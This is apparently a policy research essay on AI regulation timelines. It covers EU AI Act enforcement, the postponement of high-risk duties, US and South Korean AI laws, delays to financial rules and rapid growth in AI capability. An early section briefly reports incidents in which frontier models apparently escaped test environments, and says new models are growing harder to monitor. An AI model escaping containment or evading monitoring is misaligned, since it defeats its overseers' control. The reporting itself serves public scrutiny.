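The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the Office now expected developers to have used the first year to write their documents and either sign the code or find another way to comply.

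More than 30 companies had received requests from the EU by September 1, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Most of these requests may have had nothing to do with frontier risks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, drawing on another outlet's reporting, describes them as questions about copyright, separate from the security questions sent to selected AI labs.

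On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office's steps have been milder. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments the models can't escape.

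*彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received a second request and had answered it by November 24. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By December 6, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

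A case could fail because the act exempts research, testing and development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the act clearly doesn't apply to testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has customers there. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

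The answer affects more than these two cases, because if the exemption covers everything before release, a frontier duty that started on time may still not apply when a company first runs its most capable model. If the Commission's view prevails, developers would have to consider the act much earlier in a model's development. We can therefore learn little about protection from a start date unless we also know which activities the duty covers.

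The AI Office also has few people for this work. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission proposed adding 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

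### The campaign for delay

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote to the Commission asking for a two-year pause on both the model duties, due to start within weeks, and the high-risk duties, due a year later. The Commission said at the time that there would be no pause, and the model duties began on August 2.

The US government was also pressing the EU to weaken its rules. In April 2025 it objected to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In September, Draghi called for a pause on only the high-risk rules, which was narrower than the pause the companies had requested.

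The companies' best argument was that, without finished technical standards, a company could spend money on a risk-control system and later find that the standards called for something different. The act's high-risk duties are general, such as managing risks, using suitable data and making systems accurate enough. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these duties into detailed specifications, and a company that followed an approved standard could presume that it complied with the matching parts of the act. Those standards were late, and many countries had also not set up the authorities and testing bodies that the law required.

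On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package that month, saying it would weaken people's rights. The high-risk rules are meant to protect people such as job applicants and borrowers, who may not know that an AI system has assessed them. A delay leaves them without that protection, even if companies have good reasons for needing more time.

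### From a readiness condition to fixed dates

Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for high-risk uses would start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and those for AI safety components would start 12 months after. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would start on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposal did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

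The condition addressed the cause of the delay. The public wouldn't have to wait until the end of 2027 if the standards arrived early, and companies would still have some time to use standards that arrived late. For example, if the Commission had confirmed readiness on March 1, 2027, the duties for high-risk uses would have started on September 1, three months before the latest date.

But companies would have had to plan without knowing the date, and might have had only six months' notice. The condition would also have given some companies influence over their own deadline, because industry experts sit on the committees that write European standards. An expert whose employer wanted more time would have had a reason to let the work take longer.

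Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates that companies could plan around. They agreed on the main terms in May 2026, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final law replaced the readiness condition with fixed delays. They chose the two latest start dates the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty by ruling out an earlier start, even if the standards were finished early.

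The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun. Until then, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a start date that was still law but would probably change.

The high-risk rule was likely to be postponed rather than dropped, so the simple model of preparation above needs one change. Suppose preparing without standards costs 10, preparing later with standards costs 7, and rushing because the old date holds costs 16. If *p* is the chance that the old date holds, waiting costs 16 × *p* + 7 × (1 − *p*), or 7 + 9 × *p*. This is less than 10 only if *p* is below one third, compared with 62.5% in the original model, so a company needed stronger doubts about the date to justify waiting. But many companies could reasonably have had such doubts by early 2026, because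 the Commission itself had proposed the postponement.

The regulation tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates, but if they are late again, companies can repeat the argument they used to win the first postponement. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first duties start. It is further along on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on people's rights, and is taking comments on it until January 15, 2027.

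### Systems that stay outside the high-risk rules

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The 16-month postponement therefore also extends this exemption to systems that enter the market during those months.

The amending law clarifies that the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it leaves the design unchanged. If it launches the same tool in January 2028 instead, it has to comply from the first sale.

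This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027, which is the rush that Kaplow warned about. It also gives them a reason not to make large improvements afterwards. How much this matters depends on what regulators count as a significant change. AI products tend to change often, so many exempt systems may lose their exemption within a few years. The ones that stay exempt could be those whose makers have improved them least.

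Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the systems are old. Cooley lists this as an extension from August 2026, but the original 2024 act already set the 2030 date for older systems.

### What the same law loosened and tightened

Lawmakers mostly kept the content of the high-risk duties but narrowed some of them. AI in machinery will now mainly fall under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law. The definition of a safety component now excludes functions that only make a product more convenient or efficient. Companies have a weaker duty to train their staff in AI, and more medium-sized companies can use simplified paperwork.

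Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's other proposals to relax the act. The Commission had wanted to drop the rule that companies must register a system used in a sensitive area even if they judge that it isn't high-risk. Lawmakers kept this requirement in a simpler form. They also restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

The law added two bans, which began on December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that create child sexual abuse material. The bans also apply to general tools if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Systems already on the market are not exempt. The law gave companies just over four months to comply with these bans, while it gave other companies an extra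 16 months to meet their obligations.

The AI Office also now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A chatbot and its underlying model can therefore have the same supervisor, which should make it harder for a developer to blame a problem with one on the other. The law sets out how the office can inspect companies remotely or on site, and lets it recover its costs from those that break the rules. The office took on this work while waiting for more staff.

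The EU's sustainability reform began with a separate law that only postponed deadlines, but the law amending the AI rules changed dates and content together. Supporters of the high-risk rules therefore kept the bargaining power of an approaching deadline.

### American and South Korean dates

Outside the EU, some of the main AI laws have also kept their dates while others have moved.

| Law | Who it mainly covers | Earlier start date | Later change |
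|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 1, 2026 | None before it took effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 90 days after signature | Start moved to January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems | February 1, 2026 | Moved to June 30, 2026, then replaced by a law starting January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact uses, generative AI and very large models | January 22, 2026 | Started on time, with no fines for at least a year |

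California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, only three months before it took effect. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Three months was probably enough because the largest developers had already published voluntary safety policies. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, so the law that started on time was already a compromise, like the later Basel liquidity rule.

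Frontier duties can be postponed and weakened too, as they were in New York. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after they agreed to amend it. If the act had started 90 days after signature, it would have applied from March 2026, but the amendments moved the date to January 2027. They also brought the duties closer to California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York made these changes before any developer had to comply. Congress also acted before small companies had to comply with the auditor's check, but it exempted them, while New York kept a weaker duty.

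Colorado's law resembled the EU's high-risk rules. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Businesses called it unworkable, and the governor had doubts about it when he signed it in May 2024. Legislators failed to agree on changes in August 2025, so they postponed the law by five months. In May 2026, weeks before the new date, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on telling people about automated decisions. Companies that waited did not have to build the risk-management programmes the original law required.

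South Korea kept its start date but delayed the penalties. Its government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year and would help companies understand their duties in the meantime. Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A large developer therefore has little financial reason to comply early, although it may still want to avoid a dispute with the government.

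The US federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules.

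An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed this one. But the threat of an override makes every state's dates less credible. A developer preparing for New York's January 2027 date has to consider the chance that a court or Congress will intervene, or that the state's own legislature will change the law. For the largest developers the effect is probably modest, because they already have to do much of the same work for California and the EU.

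### Why Europe delayed the high-risk duties but not the frontier ones

Lobbying alone doesn't explain the difference. The July 2025 letter asked the Commission to pause both sets of duties. Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American, and much of the American pressure concerned the rules for those models. If lobbying alone had decided which dates moved, the frontier duties should have been delayed too.

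The EU had also prepared better for the frontier duties than for the high-risk rules. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, shortly before the frontier duties began, so developers had a detailed description of one way to comply, while companies with high-risk systems had no finished standards to follow. The rest of the act mostly fits the same pattern. The rules on labelling AI content had their own code, with more than 180 signatories by early August 2026, and they started on time for new systems. The bans, which needed neither a code nor a standard, also started on time.

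Guidance for the frontier duties was easier to prepare because they cover only a handful of developers, with whom the AI Office can hold regular talks. High-risk rules cover employers, banks, police forces and manufacturers in 27 countries, each with its own authorities. A single late standard can affect thousands of companies, many of them European, and politicians have more reason to listen to an employer in their own country than to a developer in California. Readiness and lobbying are therefore hard to separate as reasons for moving a start date, since late standards gave many companies the same legitimate complaint.

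Timing also helped keep the frontier duties on schedule. When the Commission made its proposal in November 2025, the high-risk duties were still nine months away, but the frontier duties were already in force. Postponing them would have meant suspending duties that developers had begun to meet. Lawmakers agreed on the new dates in May, so the July incidents can't explain the choice, but those incidents would have made it much harder to reopen the frontier dates afterwards.

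Finally, the frontier duties were easier to start on time because they carried no risk of a fine at first, so developers that objected to the August 2025 date had less to lose. If we count from when the Commission could enforce them, the frontier duties began in August 2026, two years after the act entered into force and when the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. The EU kept that date for the frontier duties even though the US was still objecting to its digital rules. In the weeks before, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

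## What separates delays that ended in compliance from those that did not

Banks met the 2010 Basel capital rules early, and firms complied late with the Volcker Rule, the derivatives margin rules and the online payment checks. But small American companies never had to pay for the auditor's check, the EU released most companies from sustainability reporting, and the final Basel III package is still unfinished.

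In the table, delay is the time from the first compliance date to the latest one. Content counts as reopened if regulators or legislators set out to change the agreed rule before most firms had to comply.

| Rule | Delay | Postponements | Who could postpone | Content reopened? | Large firms already complying? | Could outsiders see readiness? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III capital (2010) | None | 0 | Basel Committee members | No | Yes, by the end of 2014 | Only as totals | Met as written |
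| Final Basel III (2017) | 5 years for EU trading rules, no date yet in the US | 1 joint, then 2 in the EU | Each jurisdiction | Yes | In some countries | Only supervisors, in the EU | Unfinished, with dilution so far |
| Auditor's check for small companies | 5 years | 6 | SEC, without a limit | Yes | Yes, from 2004 | Hardly | Abandoned |
| Volcker Rule | 1 year for trading, 3 for most old fund stakes | 3 | Federal Reserve, within a legal limit | Only after the main deadlines | For trading desks | Hardly | Met late |
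| EU sustainability reporting | 2 years | 1 | EU legislators | Yes | Yes, in most countries | Through surveys | Abandoned for about 90%, diluted for the rest |
| Derivatives margin | Up to 2 years 9 months | 3 | International bodies, then national regulators | No | Yes, from 2016 | Only for large firms | Met late |
| Online payment checks | 15 months in the EU, 30 in the UK | 1 in the EU, 3 in the UK | EBA and national authorities | No | No phase-in by size | Yes | Met late |

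Some of these entries are judgement calls. Some online card payments still did not comply with the authentication rule months after the EU deadline. A few old fund stakes avoided the Volcker Rule because regulators loosened it before the last extensions ran out.

### Long delays and repeated delays

The auditor's check and the final Basel package had the longest delays, and neither has ended in full compliance. Sustainability reporting is the worst fit for this link between longer delays and weaker compliance, because EU lawmakers postponed it by only two years and narrowed it ten months later, while the smallest derivatives firms got almost three extra years and still had to exchange margin. It is also unclear whether long delays cause weak compliance, since a rule that regulators don't want to enforce will keep being delayed until someone repeals it.

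In the preparation model, a distant date is less credible mainly because opponents get more chances to attack it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a government drops the rule, and a firm prepares early only if the date has at least a 62.5% chance of surviving. A date four years away has a 66% chance, so the firm prepares early. A date five years away has a 59% chance, so the firm waits.

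Repeated postponements lower credibility more directly, because firms learn from each one what kind of regulator they face. The company in the earlier example gave its date a 78% chance of holding at first and 52% after one postponement. A second postponement would lower this to 35% and a third to 31%, close to the 30% it would give if it knew the regulator was yielding. Most of the drop comes from the first two postponements, so it shouldn't matter much that margin had three and the auditor's check had six.

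Sustainability reporting is the worst fit here too, because the EU narrowed it after a single pause. The Volcker Rule also fits badly. The Fed granted all three general extensions the law allowed, so banks could learn that it was lenient without expecting a fourth.

### Reopening the content

Firms complied with all four rules whose content was not reopened before the main deadlines, but have not fully complied with any of the three that officials or legislators did reopen. No other column in the table separates the outcomes as well. American bank regulators made especially extensive changes in March 2026, when they rescinded their 2023 Basel proposal, as R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes, and published a new one.

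The pattern is partly true by definition, because nobody can weaken a rule without reopening it. We would like to know how often a review leaves a rule unchanged. The SEC staff's 2011 review of the auditor's check left the requirement in place for mid-sized companies, but they had been complying for years.

The preparation model suggests that reopening a rule matters more than moving its date because reopening lets firms hope to avoid some of the work. Suppose that in either case a firm gives its date a 50% chance of holding and that, as before, preparing now costs 10 and a rush costs 16. If the only alternative is the same rule at a later date, the firm will have to spend 10 eventually, so waiting costs 13 on average and the firm should prepare now. If the alternative is an even chance of repeal or of a lighter rule that costs 7, waiting costs 9.75 on average, so the firm should wait.

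This would explain how the margin rules and the payment checks survived several postponements. Firms had reason to doubt the dates, but much less reason to think the duties would disappear.

The Volcker Rule fits the explanation worst. Regulators softened its details before the main deadlines, but banks could not expect them to remove a ban that Congress had put in the statute. Several banks closed their proprietary trading desks early.

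### Other countries, investors and early compliers

Cross-border waiting clearly mattered for the final Basel package, since European and British regulators cited American delay when they moved their dates. It makes a deadline less credible because a domestic regulator can't control what other countries do. The margin rules fit this explanation worst. They also came from international bodies that could not bind anyone, and they cover business that can move between financial centres, yet the EU's five-month late start did not set off a chain of further delays. One likely reason is that a bank that collects margin protects itself, so a country gains something even if it starts before the others.

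Pressure from investors rewards companies for preparing early, even when few believe the deadline will hold. This may have helped with the first Basel capital rules. But investors also wanted sustainability reports, and the EU still released most companies from publishing them, so this explanation fits the cases worst. The share prices of small American companies rose when the SEC postponed the auditor's check, which suggests that investors can also favour delay.

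Early compliance by large firms doesn't distinguish the delays that ended in compliance from those that did not. Large firms were already complying with the margin rules when regulators postponed the last phases, and large companies were already paying for the auditor's check when Congress exempted small ones.

Regulators' ability to see how many firms were ready looks like a more promising explanation. They could see that most cards and merchants were ready for the payment checks, while the SEC could only guess how many small companies had prepared. But the margin rules survived even though nobody published figures on how many small firms were ready.

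### Elections and fading memories

A change of government preceded both the loosening of the Volcker Rule and the weakest American version of the final Basel package. This explanation fits the auditor's check worst, because Congress exempted small companies from the check in the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened many other financial rules.

An upcoming election can make a compliance date less credible even if the government goes on to win. Suppose the current government would keep the date with 90% probability and its challenger with 30%. If each is equally likely to win an election held before that date, the firm sees a 60% chance that the date will hold, just under the 62.5% it needs to start preparing. It therefore waits, and may still be unprepared when the government wins.

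Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, offers a broader explanation, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Banks are few, rich and well organised, while the investors and taxpayers who benefit from safer banks are scattered. During a crisis, ambitious politicians find it worthwhile to organise them, and Congress passes a reform. Once the public loses interest, the banks regain their usual advantage. Regulators then implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back.

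The cycle has no fixed length. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) notes that the American securities laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century without much change, while Congress and regulators began cutting back Dodd-Frank within a few years. One reason Coffee gives is that the 1929 crash had more obvious villains, and the reforms addressed their conduct. After 2008 the public was angry about bailouts but had no strong views on leverage ratios. Lenders could also argue that lighter rules would make credit easier to get, which many voters and politicians wanted.

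Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019) tested part of this argument in *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, using data from 94 countries between 1973 and 2015. They found that governments tightened financial regulation after a crisis but started loosening it again a few years later. After a decade, regulation was back to its pre-crisis level. In a VoxEU column, the researchers put the turning point at about three years, roughly the length of the average banking crisis in their sample. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) found that governments loosened regulation during ten famous booms since the 18th century.

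If firms know this history, they should have less faith in a compliance date that falls many years after the crisis behind the rule. The margin rules fit this explanation worst, because they still reached their last group of firms in September 2022, 14 years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The exemption from the auditor's check came eight years after the accounting scandals but less than two years after Lehman's failure, so whether it supports the explanation depends on which crisis we count.

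Coffee argued in 2018 that Europe was better protected from the cycle because no single party or leader can take control of the EU. Saka and colleagues also did not find enough evidence of the cycle in EU countries. The EU has since postponed and softened its trading rules and cut its sustainability rules. This weakens Coffee's argument but doesn't refute it, because sustainability reporting was not a response to the financial crisis, and the EU was applying most of the final Basel package before the US had adopted a final rule.

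### Deadlines for the agencies that write rules

Congress also sets statutory deadlines for regulators, which require an agency to finish a rule by a certain day. If the agency misses the deadline, firms get no compliance date, as happened to lenders under section 1071.

The Dodd-Frank Act set hundreds of these deadlines. The figures below come from the law firm Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and its reports for the third (2013), fourth (2014) and sixth (2016) anniversaries.

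| July | Deadlines passed | Still without a final rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 221 | 136 | 61.5% |
| 2013 | 279 | 172 | 61.6% |
| 2014 | 280 | 127 | 45.4% |
| 2016 | 271 | 61 | 22.5% |

Much of the improvement after 2013 came from agencies finishing overdue rules. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed if the agency still had no final rule on the day of the report, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). A rule that arrived two years late therefore no longer counted as missed. Between July 2013 and July 2014, only one more deadline passed, but the number that agencies had met with final rules rose from 107 to 153, so nearly all of those extra rules were late. Six years after the act, agencies still had not proposed rules for 80 of its 390 requirements.

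Agencies writing rules under Dodd-Frank also progressed at very different speeds. By July 2014 the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules, bank regulators 70 of 135 and the SEC 42 of 95, according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014). Time since the crisis was the same for all of them, so it can't explain the gap. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, argue that an agency schedules its rules according to its capacity and what is politically feasible. Having to write some rules jointly, including the Volcker Rule, probably also slowed bank regulators down.

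Agencies also miss deadlines outside Dodd-Frank. *Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell) found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. Agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant rules, according to the study's figures as quoted in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025). *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) estimated that agencies met about half of their statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014. A firm that knew only this figure would give an agency a 50% chance of finishing a rule on time, which is too low to justify early preparation in the model.

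Agencies met nearly 80% of the deadlines courts set. Atherley attributes part of the difference between these and statutory deadlines to enforcement. When an agency misses a statutory deadline, often nobody has the right to sue, and a judge weighs several factors before ordering the agency to act. Congress can hold hearings or threaten an agency's budget, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) explains, but it has little time to do so. Judges may also choose dates they know an agency can meet, which may explain some of the difference.

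Stricter enforcement also has drawbacks. An agency with a fixed budget can meet one deadline by neglecting other work. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines more often issued interim final rules, which skip prior public comment, and Atherley cites other research that links deadlines to weaker analysis. A tight deadline can therefore produce a badly drafted rule, which gives firms good reason to ask regulators to postpone it. Wu suggests rewarding punctual agencies with lighter court review, but accepts that this could let bad rules through.

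### What seven cases cannot settle

Costly or badly drafted rules attract more requests for both delay and dilution. Delay and dilution could therefore occur together even if neither caused the other. In a hypothetical set of 50 costly rules and 50 easy ones, regulators delay 80% of the costly rules and 20% of the easy ones. They dilute 70% of the costly rules and 10% of the easy ones, and the chance that they dilute a rule is the same whether or not they delayed it. They end up diluting 29 of the 50 delayed rules (58%) and 11 of the 50 that start on time (22%), even though delay has no effect on dilution in this example.

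The auditor's check may be an example of this. Coffee, who generally regards the retreat from reform as a victory for organised interests, accepts that the check cost small companies too much. Coffee also thinks that Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for closer supervision of banks was probably too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which may be too high, since Countrywide, the largest American subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, fell between the two figures. Even an expert can find it hard to judge how far to loosen a rule to correct it without undermining it.

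The seven rules are also well known, mostly because people fought over them. Rules that took effect without a fight after a short delay attract few studies, so the sample probably makes delay look more dangerous than it is. But the sample also leaves out rules that regulators never finished, because those rules never had a compliance date to postpone. For example, Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks, and their drafts would have made some senior bankers wait up to four years for as much as 60% of their incentive pay. By 2018 the regulators had not adopted a rule, according to Coffee.

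Four of the seven rules ended in compliance, on time or late. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true share among all such rules could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. The cases also aren't independent, because the Basel Committee helped write three of the rules, and the Dodd-Frank Act contains both the Volcker Rule and the exemption from the auditor's check.

Some claims have evidence from within a single case, which is less exposed to these problems. In 2009 the SEC gave companies' likely lack of preparation as a reason for postponing the auditor's check again, and the European Commission cited American delay in its own decisions. Official reasons can be pretexts, but these at least show how one delay helped justify the next. Most online card payments began to follow the authentication rule only after the EU deadline, although most of the technology was already in place,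 which suggests that enforcement mattered as well as readiness. The EBA's 9% capital exercise, which had a comparison group, provides the best evidence that a near deadline changes what banks do.

The 2010 Basel package provides the most useful evidence on the effect of reopening a rule. The same committee set capital and liquidity rules for the same banks, and weakened only the liquidity rule, which it had planned to review. But it may have planned the review because it expected to find mistakes in a new kind of rule.

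The claims about repeated postponement and visible readiness have weaker support. They rest on comparisons between rules that differ in many other ways, and the margin rules are a counterexample to both. Evidence from many countries supports the claim that reform fades after a crisis, but that evidence describes the general level of regulation and can't predict what will happen to a particular rule.

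## What a delay costs when AI capability grows quickly

Large banks' total assets grew by only 12% between June 2011 and December 2014, while the banks waited for their rules. At that pace, the average bank would grow by about 4% during a 16-month delay to a capital rule. A measure of AI capability that doubles every four months grows by 4% in a week.

### Turning months into growth

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) during a delay of *m* months. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. A quantity that doubles every four months would double four times in that period, becoming 16 times as large.

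| Length of delay | Doubling every 9 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 16 months | 3.4 | 4.9 | 16 |
| 24 months | 6.3 | 10.8 | 64 |

For frontier AI, the 16-month row is only an illustration, because the duties the EU postponed cover things like hiring tools. New York's delay of its frontier law, which lasted a little over nine months, is a closer example. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about fivefold.

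### Which rate fits which quantity

Computing power grows more slowly than some measures of what models can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, when sales rose roughly sixfold, equivalent to doubling every 4.6 months. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, though it expects this growth to slow. If growth continued at that rate, capacity would increase by a factor of between seven and eight in 16 months.

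METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how difficult a task a single agent can complete. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, and it usually finishes the tasks it can do much faster than a person would.

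Horizons have been growing faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow 22-fold in 16 months.

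Which column of the table to use depends on the question. For a rule with a computing-power threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 operations, the more relevant doubling time is nine months, although training runs may grow faster or slower than chip sales. For the number of agents that companies can run at once, it is five or six months. For the difficulty of the software tasks an agent can do, the best current figure is four months or a little less, and the older trend is seven months.

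METR's data measure how fast horizons grow more reliably than how long they are. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported that one Claude model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long they would take a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the delay calculation, which uses only the doubling time.

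However, small errors in the doubling time change the growth estimate considerably. If the true figure is within 10% of four months, growth over 16 months is between 12-fold and 22-fold. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives a doubling time of 4.3 months with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, which implies 9-fold to 20-fold growth over the same period.

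The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time could keep shrinking because AI companies use their models to develop better ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of this speed-up, so halving it could count that part twice. But if a four-month doubling time fell to two months halfway through a 16-month delay, capability would grow 64-fold instead of 16-fold.

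Even specialists have trouble predicting capability a year ahead. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above roughly 40 hours. By March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative. Legislators who set a compliance date two years away know even less about what models will be able to do by then.

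### Why danger can grow faster or slower than the measure

A 16-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 16 times as dangerous, partly because the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. On Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 and 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

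The score rose about 20-fold in 14 months, a slightly shorter period than the AI Act's postponement. But in the same results, the share of problems that the best model got wrong fell 40-fold, and the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) rose about 770-fold. The score is already close to 100%, so it can't double again even if models keep improving at mathematics.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but they have a similar problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to find out how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

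Progress may also be slower on work that nobody can check automatically. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability had sped up since 2024, but most of its evidence came from programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. In METR's latest update, staff asked models to design tests that METR could use in its own research, and none of the designs was good enough. The best model was close, though, while a year earlier every model had been well below the standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

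The strongest criticism of METR's chart uses data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff hand to their models. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A lower level alone would not change the effect of a delay, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If that continues, the four-month column overstates how much models improve at ordinary work during a delay. However, Naam's comparison relies on converting scores from a different index into METR's units, and four months is a short period for measuring a trend.

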